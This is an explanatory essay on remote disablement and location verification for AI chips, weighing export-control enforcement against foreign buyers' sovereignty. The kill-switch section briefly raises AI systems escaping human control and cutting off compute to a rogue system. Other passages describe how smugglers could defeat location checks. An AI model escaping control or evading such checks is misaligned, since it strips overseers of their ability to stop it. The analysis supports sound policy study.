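# Remote disablement of AI chips and the sovereignty of foreign buyers

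## What remote disablement is and why foreign buyers object to it

Remote disablement means that someone other than a machine's owner slows, locks or stops it after its sale. Makers of cars and farm equipment have been able to do this for years. Researchers and policy institutes have since proposed the same for the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). American companies design most of these chips, and governments and companies all over the world want to buy them.

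A well-known case of remote disablement began in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city that Russian forces occupied in early March 2022. Over several weeks, soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership there. They took 27 tractors, harvesters and other machines worth nearly $5 million and sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister) reported that GPS tracked the machines as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt, and that the thieves then found they couldn't turn the harvesters on because someone had locked them remotely.

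The evidence for this well-known story is thin. The account of the lock came from a single unnamed contact in Melitopol. DW found some support for it in a comment from Vaderstad, a Swedish firm whose machines the same dealer stocked, which said that a remote lock had stopped the machines. But The Drive pointed out that the reports did not identify who sent the command. It is also unclear whether the lock held, because the contact believed the thieves had already found consultants in Russia to get round it.

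In Melitopol the lock helped the rightful owner, and many people cheered. But anyone who can send the command can lock the machine, whether or not they have a right to it. A farmer who had paid in full for a harvester would have had no more control over the lock than the soldiers did.

### AI chips as national infrastructure

An AI chip is a processor built for the heavy arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. All are American except Huawei, which is Chinese. Manufacturing is just as concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the main manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and its key equipment suppliers are mostly in countries allied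 with the United States.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies own just over 5%. That leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, including smaller American cloud companies.

Governments outside the two big powers have started to treat their AI chips roughly as they treat power stations. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls AI a "foundational governing infrastructure" that will affect how states take decisions and deliver services. A tax office or hospital system that relies on AI models also relies on the chips that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) records that India's data centre policy and the European Commission's plan for AI both present domestic data centres as a matter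 of national or European interest.

Hosting a data centre at home gives a country less control than those policies imply. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, an initial estimate based on public data. Many foreign governments therefore already depend on firms subject to American law, even if no chip can be disabled remotely.

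### Export controls and the smuggling problem

Export controls forbid companies to ship certain goods without a government's permission. For a controlled chip, that permission is an export licence, which covers shipment to a named buyer or place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. The US government has been tightening its controls on China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and it restricted sales of advanced AI chips there in October 2022 and again a year later.

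US export rules also cover friendly countries, because the first buyer can pass chips on to others, and the rules change often. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the recent changes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the scheme. In January 2026 it eased the policy on some advanced chips, and in July it gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment.

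The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The rule also covers chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

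An export licence gives officials no way to find a chip once it has left the port. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite the controls, though the estimate carries significant uncertainty.

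This is where the idea of a control inside the chip comes from, and one version of it should appeal to foreign buyers. O'Gara and colleagues reason that if the US government fears smuggling through a third country, it may extend its controls to that country. A reliable way to see where chips have gone, and to deactivate those that turn up in a restricted place, could let sales to the third country continue. The year after they published this, BIS extended its controls to five countries for that reason.

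A data centre company in Malaysia might therefore have to accept a chip with a built-in control to avoid a licence requirement. But the same researchers concede that officials might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before rolling back export controls, and would probably want to keep several layers of defence anyway. The company could end up with the built-in control and still need a licence.

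### From reporting a location to stopping a chip

The proposals differ greatly in how much power they give an outsider. Location reporting, for which US bills such as the Chip Security Act use the term "location verification", provides evidence of where a chip is without affecting its operation. Every stronger proposal is a form of remote disablement and needs an off-switch, which is a mechanism in the chip, its firmware or its software that makes disablement possible. The press usually calls this a "kill switch".

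| Control | What happens to the chip | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | It keeps working normally | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Slowing | It runs at a fraction of its normal speed | Needs research and development |
| Region lock | It loses functions where nobody can confirm its location | Needs research and development |
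| Stopping | It does no useful work | Needs research and development |

Slowing a chip may be no milder than stopping it. Ansari describes a design from the research institute RAND in which a chip without valid permission drops to 1% of its normal performance. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would then do the work of 100 running at full speed.

Moving from location reporting to a region lock is a big step for the buyer, though it looks small to an engineer because both can use the same measurement. O'Gara and colleagues describe systems that estimate a chip's position from how quickly it answers servers in known places. A slow connection makes the estimate less precise, and a regulator might then assume the chip is somewhere prohibited. Under location reporting, such an error leads to a query or an inspection, but under a region lock a lawful customer loses the use of the chip. The researchers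 list the rate of these false alarms among the open questions.

The most detailed designs for the stronger controls rely on a chip licence, a signed digital message that lets a chip run for a limited time or amount of work. Whoever holds the secret signing key, the authorizer, can disable a chip by withholding the next message. This differs from an export licence, which permits a shipment and leaves Washington able only to refuse later ones once the goods have arrived. The owner of a chip that needs chip licences must keep getting new ones for as long as the chip is in use.

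"Kill switch" can also mean an emergency way to stop an AI system that has escaped human control, as in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The two meanings overlap in a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would need valid authorization to work. Withholding authorization would also cut off the computing a rogue system needs. A foreign buyer may well approve of that purpose but would still want to know who controls the authorization.

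### Who might use the switch

Within weeks of the Melitopol story, the novelist and technology campaigner Cory Doctorow warned that anyone able to "pressure, hack, or convince" John Deere could disable any of its tractors anywhere. If AI chips had a similar mechanism, the vendor, the US government acting through the vendor, or a hacker could disable them.

A vendor's motives would be mostly commercial. Doctorow argues that Deere built its locks to control American farmers, and that stopping looters was incidental. Chip companies have similar incentives. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who buy Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk and train AI on them, in breach of the company's terms, and suggest that vendors might use hardware controls to keep the gaming and AI markets separate. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of its chips. Still, a vendor that disabled paying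 customers' chips would lose business, and buyers can write penalties for doing so into their contracts.

Contracts help much less against the US government, because an American company has to follow American law whatever it has promised a foreign customer. In a later post on Pluralistic, Doctorow wrote that Donald Trump could order Deere to immobilize tractors on a whim. That is speculation, but American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company.

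Contracts and diplomatic relationships don't restrain an intruder who steals the signing key. If chips respond to a signed command to stop, the thief can send that command to all of them. If chips instead need a steady supply of licences, the thief can sign licences for smuggled chips, but could stop lawful ones only by sabotaging the service that issues the real licences. Doctorow gives the example of a car dealer who fits remote immobilizers in case a borrower misses a payment. Someone who hacks the dealer can immobilize every car the dealer has sold. An authorizer for AI chips would presumably guard its key far better than a car dealer does, but an attacker would also have far more to gain.

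### Sovereignty, leverage and dependency

In this debate, "sovereignty" can refer to anything from where data sits to whose norms a model follows. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, ranging from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A narrower definition is more useful for judging an off-switch. Here, sovereignty means a state's ability to keep its essential computing running without another state's consent. A country can import all its chips and still be sovereign in this sense, provided that the chips would keep working during a dispute with the exporter.

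Leverage is what one party can make another do by threatening to withhold something the other needs. Dependency is how much a buyer would lose, given its alternatives, if others withdrew supply, permission or support. The two often go together, but a buyer may depend heavily on a supplier that cannot make a believable threat, perhaps because carrying it out would ruin the supplier's own sales.

Suppose a country runs its public services on 50,000 American chips. If Washington refuses further export licences, the country cannot expand, but its installed chips keep running. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware generally lasts for several years. It also finds that world stocks grow so fast that the last two years' shipments make up a large majority of the total, so the country would soon fall behind. Washington already has this leverage, but it takes effect slowly, which gives the other government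 time to negotiate or look for other suppliers. If the chips also need renewed licences to keep operating, the authorizer can disable all 50,000 as soon as the current licences expire.

An off-switch can change how a buyer behaves even if nobody uses it. A government that knows of one must either pay for spare computing that runs without American permission or be more cautious about opposing the United States on unrelated matters such as trade. It also has to guess at the intentions of future American administrations. Miller & Chevalier observe that since the start of 2025 the United States has made more use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy, whereas it previously used them mainly for national security. In Pluralistic (2026), Doctorow describes countries that knew the United States had planted "demolition charges" in their digital infrastructure and trusted the international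 order to keep it from setting them off.

Defenders of remote disablement can fairly reply that the United States would have strong reason not to use it on a friendly country, because a single use would frighten other customers. This argument is persuasive in ordinary times but weaker in a crisis, when a state most needs its computers and Washington would be most tempted to disable them.

Ansari concludes that the main objection to remote disablement is political and that better engineering alone cannot remove it. Ansari draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work with the consent of the states they visit and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

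The Gulf states, European cloud operators, India and other friendly buyers have to decide whether they could accept any chip with an off-switch, and whether a chip that only reports its location is fundamentally different or just a step towards one. Their answers depend largely on how much a switch would add to the leverage Washington already has over each of them, and on whether anyone else would have a say in its use.

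## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

A smuggler can block a remote stop command by keeping an AI chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, where the chip works just as well. Such a command may be good enough for a harvester, which works in open fields within reach of a mobile network. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. The chip should instead stop by itself unless a recent approval has reached it. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding to keep the train moving.

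Requiring a fresh licence affects lawful owners as well as smugglers. If communication fails, a chip that waits for a stop command keeps running, but a chip with a deadman's switch stops when its licence expires. A cut cable therefore has the same effect as a refusal to renew the licence, and an authorizer could for a while pass off a refusal as a technical delay.

### How Petrie's off-switch works

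Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. It also keeps a usage allowance, which is a count of how many more operations it will let through. Licensing then works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero, so the chip can do no useful work.
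2. Each block generates a random number 128 bits long, and the chip sends these numbers to the authorizer, probably by way of the owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs each number with its secret key. The result is the chip licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
5. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
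6. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

The random number stops an owner from reusing a licence, because each licence works only for the number it was issued for. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching one that already has a licence is about one in 10^25. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use about that many licences in five years if they renewed twice a day, so Petrie evidently has frequent renewal in mind.

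The circuit that checks signatures has roughly 9,000 logic gates and takes up most of each block. A whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit, because experience with payment terminals and smartcards suggests that protecting small circuits against attack takes extra space. Even blocks three times as large would use about 1.5% of an H100's transistors. Fitting the blocks into the design is a harder problem than finding space for them, because it would take leading chip designers a good deal of work. Petrie accepts that it could complicate the chip's physical design.

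Petrie wants so many blocks so that an attacker has no single target. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary logic around them. But the owner needs all the blocks to keep working. Petrie concedes that flaws in them could prevent legitimate use, but expects the methods that chip designers already use for other components to keep this risk down. Those methods would have to be very reliable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and one failed block was enough to spoil the chip's results, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failure. A country with 50,000 of these chips could expect to lose around 500.

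### What the design means for a foreign owner

If a data centre in Abu Dhabi running those 50,000 chips loses power, every allowance is back at zero when the power returns. The blocks generate new random numbers, so any licences issued before the cut are useless. The authorizer has to sign 500 million new licences before the whole site is running again. Computers can sign them quickly, but the site must be able to send requests to the authorizer and receive the licences. If a storm or an attack took out communications along with the power, the chips would stay down until someone restored contact. A routine restart for maintenance also needs the authorizer's cooperation.

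While the power stays on, the length of each licence determines how long an owner can keep using the chips without a new one. Petrie suggests that licences could last for days, which would give an owner time to work around a broken connection by using a satellite link or carrying storage devices by hand. That should be long enough to deal with an accidental outage. A government that stopped receiving licences because of a political dispute would have the same few days to settle it before its chips stopped working.

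The government could stretch that time by leaving most of its chips idle. Petrie describes the allowance as counting operations, not hours, so a chip that is switched on but idle should use very little of it. If licences covered three days of full use, a country that ran a tenth of its chips at a time might keep essential services going for a month. This would work only if the power never failed.

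Longer licences would be better for the buyer. A chip that needed approval once a year would leave time to negotiate or find other suppliers. But a longer licence could also give a smuggler more time to use a stolen or diverted chip, up to a year in this case. No engineering can remove that conflict as long as lawful and unlawful owners have the same chip.

One of Petrie's alternative block designs could let an owner restart its chips after a power cut without asking anyone. The block numbers its requests in order and stores the count permanently. Petrie includes this design because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is working properly. The authorizer could predict the request numbers, so it could presumably sign a year's licences in advance and let the owner keep them. Every block on the chip would have to use this design, and the authorizer would have to agree to give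 up much of its control.

Petrie would build the public key into the circuit itself, which leaves less room for mistakes or deliberate misconfiguration than writing it in after manufacture. But for its whole life, the chip would then accept only licences signed with the matching secret key. If the European Union bought 100,000 of these chips and later persuaded Washington to let a European agency authorize them, Washington would have to hand over that secret key, because nobody could change the public key in the chips. The agency could never be sure that no copy remained in the United States.

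Renewing a licence also sends data out of the data centre. Some sensitive data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside network connection, partly to prevent data theft over the internet. Petrie acknowledges that their operators may be uneasy about letting out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers. The amount could well be larger, since 10,000 blocks producing 16 bytes each would make 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. Random numbers also look just like encrypted data, so an owner could not tell from the messages alone whether the chip was sending anything else.

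Petrie aims for blocks that nobody can use to leak data, interfere with calculations or stop lawful use. To check for hidden changes, auditors would examine the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips. A foreign government would probably want its own experts to do this, but few countries have the laboratories for it. The audit also would not show whether the authorizer will keep issuing licences.

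### Losing the keys

A foreign owner also depends on how well the authorizer protects its signing keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could issue another licence, and the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. The same would happen if the authorizer closed down and nobody took over its keys. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several parts of the world, holding the keys in specialized secure devices, and strictly controlling physical access to them.

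Anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could license smuggled chips. The authorizer couldn't fix this on chips already in use, because their public key can't be changed. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft would affect fewer chips, or requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

Losing the signing key mainly hurts the chips' owners, while its theft mainly hurts the authorizer. A precaution against one can make the other more likely, since each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A buyer would want many copies, preferably including one in its own country. An authorizer worried about smuggling would want few, all under its own guard, and the authorizer would normally decide.

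### Offline licensing and the firmware route

Petrie's blocks need new hardware, but an older group of proposals, known as offline licensing, would start from security features that some chips already have. The licensing is called offline because a licence is a small file that an owner can carry to a chip that never connects to the internet. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) both set out the general idea. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware.

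In this version, each file names one chip, carries a licence number and permits a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. Petrie's example permits 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at typical data-centre chip speeds. The chip checks the signature, permanently records that it has used the licence, and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it stops computing until the owner supplies one.

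One important advantage for owners over the 2025 design is that the chip can store several unused licences. A power cut still wipes out whatever remains of the current licence, but the chip can then start on the next. Owners could also save licences outside the chip. At Petrie's example rate, a year's supply would be 52 small files per chip, and a government that kept them in a safe could keep its computers running through a long dispute with Washington.

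Petrie lists this stockpiling as an attack on the system, and suggests that regulators could require proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more. For a friendly buyer, though, the stockpile might be the only thing that makes the scheme acceptable. Hardware limits could lead regulators to grant some of what the buyer wants, because the chip must record used licences in tamper-resistant memory, and Petrie guesses that there may be space for only tens or hundreds of entries. With a hundred entries over five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days.

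The firmware also contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer can change the key with a signed update. That would let a regulator recover from the theft of its private key. The manufacturer could also easily transfer control from Washington to a European agency, though it could transfer control back just as easily.

In RAND's version of offline licensing, mentioned earlier, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its performance instead of stopping completely. An engineer could probably still reach the machine and tell a licensing problem from a broken chip, but this would do little for a hospital system that needed the other 99%. Ansari reports that RAND noted the scheme's resemblance to Intel On Demand, through which Intel already sells licences for certain chip functions. The comparison shows that companies can sell hardware with licensed functions, but a missing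 licence matters much more in RAND's scheme because it takes away nearly all the chip's value, not just some extra features.

The CNAS proposal gives the authorizer the most say over what the chip runs. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls the chip licence an "operating license" and would enforce it with a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The module would block the chip from working unless it had a current licence and valid, up-to-date firmware and software. CNAS presents this as a security benefit because owners would have to install fixes for newly discovered weaknesses, but they would also have to accept any other changes in the same update.

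### Adding the switch, or new conditions, after the sale

A firmware update can change the terms on which a chip operates after the buyer has paid for it. Petrie thought that offline licensing could be applied to chips already in use. If governments couldn't compel owners to install the update, BIS could make installation a condition of keeping a "presumption of approval" for future purchases, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Once an owner installs the update and the chip blocks older versions, the owner can't reverse it. A country that bought ordinary chips this year could find that its next order depended on converting them to licensed ones.

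CNAS also says in its report that governments could require the security features in new chips now and leave them unused, so that they would be ready for a rapid response later. This is prudent from Washington's point of view, but a foreign buyer would have to judge such a chip by what a later update could make it do, regardless of what it did on delivery.

A licence can also depend on almost any condition. In Petrie's firmware scheme, applicants could have to state who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. If someone's frontier AI system proved to have very dangerous abilities, regulators could delay licences more broadly, so a lawful customer might lose the use of its chips because of another company's actions. In a 2025 paper, Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only approved workloads or particular AI models. An authorizer would then have some control over which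 models a foreign state could run on its own machines.

Other proposals tie the licence to location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes chips that need regular cryptographic signatures and stop working if the licence expires, or if someone tampers with them or moves them without permission. The paper compares this to the iPhone feature that disables a lost or stolen phone. However, an iPhone's owner is the one who reports it lost, while the power to disable the chips would belong to someone else, who could use it against the owner.

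*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location securely in order to function. It also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would mostly rent computing over the internet instead. A small state that relied on renting would have no chips for anyone to disable, but its provider could cut off its access.

Who should decide whether to grant licences is mostly an open question. In the 2024 paper, Petrie doesn't specify a regulator, but says it probably shouldn't be the chip companies, because they might grant licences just to avoid the bad publicity of refusing. A foreign buyer would see that reluctance to refuse as a safeguard. CNAS recommends that the State and Commerce Departments coordinate with allies on policies and standards. It names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which matter to the supply chain, and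 the United Kingdom and the European Union as like-minded partners. None of these is in the Gulf or South Asia, where some of the most eager buyers are.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Some of the technology needed for firmware licensing is already in use. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks its firmware before starting and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie infers that the chip has the main features that firmware licensing needs, but it is unclear how much secure memory is free. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, partly because the task looked simpler than adding the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia had put on some chips in 2021. Location reporting is further along. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that cloud providers outside the United States must prove the location of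 the Nvidia data-centre chips they rent out, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

Petrie's security blocks exist only as a design. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Work on milder controls is at a similarly early stage. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues tested circuits for slowing a chip, but only in simulation, and they note that enforcement mechanisms in general remain largely policy proposals.

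For remote disablement as a whole, Ansari gives the technology the same grade, but rates its political feasibility "speculative", the lowest of four grades, because of concerns about sovereignty. The political grade is hard to interpret because Ansari adapted the scale from one engineers use to measure a technology's maturity, and "speculative" on that scale means a concept with no clear path to implementation. The grade rests on a general argument that importing states will resist giving so much power to a few chip-producing countries. That is plausible, but India, a Gulf monarchy and a European cloud company might resist to very different degrees, and a buyer with no other source of chips might not resist at all.

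Secure hardware would take years to develop and deploy. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of serious work, and Ansari cites an estimate of a further four years before enough of the chips were in use. If a company started now, it might finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which lists offline licensing among the conditions that BIS could attach to exports, also predicts that some mechanisms will need years of research, and recommends giving companies extra time to comply. O'Gara and colleagues see offline licensing as an option for the future, if the risks from AI come to justify it, or for less trusted actors. If Washington asked a friendly government to accept offline licensing, that government might reasonably wonder which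 of these reasons applied.

But these estimates are for a lock that could withstand a determined opponent with physical access to the chip, which is the subject of most of the remaining research. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware, can in principle deal with ordinary companies trying to evade the rules. A European cloud operator that installs official updates, allows inspections and wants to keep its warranty would be even easier to control. Firmware licensing would probably work on such a customer years before anyone could build a lock that works against a hostile state, so friendly buyers may have to decide whether to accept an off-switch well before the hardware version is ready.

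## Chips that only report where they are

A chip that only reports its location does not depend on a licence that can expire. If its owner unplugs the network cable, the chip keeps working, but the US government loses track of it. A foreign buyer should find this much easier to accept than a chip that stops working when it loses contact. But the equipment that checks a chip's location could later become part of a system for disabling it remotely, so the buyer also needs to know how much more such a system would require.

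Satellite positioning can locate a chip to within 3 to 100 metres, but it is easy to fake. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the think tank IAPS, cites a team that forged GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. It adds that chips inside a data centre would often fail to pick up the real signals. IAPS favours timing a chip's responses instead. This method has an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but smugglers would find it harder to cheat.

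### How timing limits distance

A timing check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

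Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is 200 times the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the one-way time is 5 milliseconds and the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

A chip could be much closer than its response time suggests, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is around nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip that took 356 milliseconds to answer could be anywhere on Earth.

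A smuggler needs to show that the chip is near the server, but can't make its answer arrive sooner than physics allows. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away. Delays work better against systems that try to pinpoint a machine. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

A satellite or radio link could carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300,000 km a second. A regulator could allow for this by using the higher speed, which would stretch the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km. But honest owners would then find it harder to show that their chips are not in a forbidden country. After some trials with real delays, IAPS thought more than half of such checks might wrongly fail.

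IAPS gives two examples in which the nearest server is in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo responds with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, so it is within 933 km of the server and almost certainly not in China. A chip resold to a company in Shanghai has a delay of 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 km away. That range includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the check can't establish whether the chip is in China, and the owner can't use it to prove that the chip is elsewhere.

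Some friendly buyers would find it harder than others to prove where their chips are. Abu Dhabi is little more than 200 km from the coast of Iran, so a server in the city would need to receive a chip's reply within about two milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Iran. A server in Europe could never rule that out for a chip in Abu Dhabi. A data centre in Lisbon, by contrast, would have a margin of well over 1,000 km.

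In 2024 IAPS estimated that several dozen servers at most would cover the world and cost less than $1 million in total over several years. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these prices "extremely tentative". At the top of both ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years. The estimate does not appear to include the cost of investigators to follow up failed checks.

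The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could put a copy on a computer in Tokyo and run the chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### What Nvidia's software reports

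Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Nvidia said then that it could not track its products after sale. Seven months later, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips.

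The product is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent sends readings on power, temperature, usage and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest families of chips, the service also checks every day that nobody has tampered with the chip's configuration. Neither the launch post nor the list of what the agent monitors, which Nvidia (2026) published with the source code, mentions a timing test.

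The dashboard shows locations, but the customer supplies them. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer places it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. A dishonest customer could label a machine in Shenzhen as being in Malaysia. Nvidia could presumably check the label against the internet address that the data comes from, though that is easy to disguise, or time the connection.

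Customers can decline all of this. Nvidia's first announcement described the service as opt-in, and a customer who has joined can leave with a single command. According to Nvidia's instructions, the agent then sends nothing more until the customer enrols it again. An offline mode saves the readings to local files, so an owner can monitor its machines without sharing anything. By default, Nvidia keeps any data it receives for 365 days.

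Cloud companies outside the United States have less choice about reporting their chips' location, because Nvidia's November 30 requirement applies to them even if they dislike Fleet Intelligence.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips. The association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

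Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026 that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

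This is one politician's memory of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass. It is also unclear how much Nvidia was agreeing to. The bill as drafted allows for facility inspections and company attestations, which need no new technology, as well as signals from the chip.

Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence. The company confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that its software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. Its new rule for cloud providers would make little sense if they had no way to comply. Engineers elsewhere also seem fairly unworried about the basic method. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus calls the problem of telling true timing signals from false ones "solvable with authenticated network connectivity".

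A rough, country-level location check looks feasible. A fairer criticism is that it is untested, because there is little public evidence on how often chips that are where they should be would fail the check across thousands of data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a smuggler who slowed a chip's responses would produce an unusually wide range of possible locations, which could alert regulators, but a lawful owner with a bad connection would produce the same result.

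### What a buyer gives up

A state whose chips report their location but can't be disabled from abroad keeps its sovereignty, in the sense used here, but gives up some secrecy. How much secrecy it gives up depends on how precise the location checks are and what other data is sent with them.

Locating a chip to within 1,000 km reveals little about a country that has already announced where its data centres are, but more precise checks would reveal more. IAPS suggests that regulators could spot large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the models they were training. A sudden change in a chip's usual delay could also show that someone had moved it. IAPS would combine the checks with a central register of each chip's serial number, buyer and location, which would give the United States an up-to-date record of friendly countries' computing power.

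Some governments will not want that inventory to include their armed forces, and *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres. A timing check also needs a live connection, which these sites may not have. An owner could carry an offline chip licence into a sealed building on a storage device, but carrying a timing check in by hand would ruin the measurement. The site would have to open a line to the outside, accept inspectors or stay out of the scheme.

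Fleet Intelligence could expose more than a location check does, because its power and usage readings show how hard each machine is working. A ministry that shared these readings with Nvidia, which has to obey American law, might reveal when it began training a large model. The ministry could at least see what it was sending, since the agent is open source and can write a sample of its output to a local file.

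O'Gara and colleagues note that location checks could also give owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips. For a company in a country that Washington suspects of diverting chips, this evidence could be worth more than the privacy the company loses, if BIS accepted it.

In a dispute with Washington, a government using Fleet Intelligence could also disconnect every machine from it in an afternoon without losing any computing power. IAPS says regulators should treat chips that stop reporting as suspicious. Washington might then refuse export licences for new chips, which it can already do.

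### From a failed check to a shutdown

A reporting chip has no way to act on a failed check. A region lock would need several more parts:

| Part | For location reporting | For a region lock |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the chip | Needed | Needed |
| Server that times the answer | Needed | Needed |
| Signed result sent back to the chip | Not needed | Needed |
| Clock or usage counter in the chip | Not needed | Probably needed, to tell how old the last result is |
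| Firmware or circuits that halt the chip | Not needed | Needed |
| Rule on what counts as a failure | Decides whom officials investigate | Decides whose chips stop |

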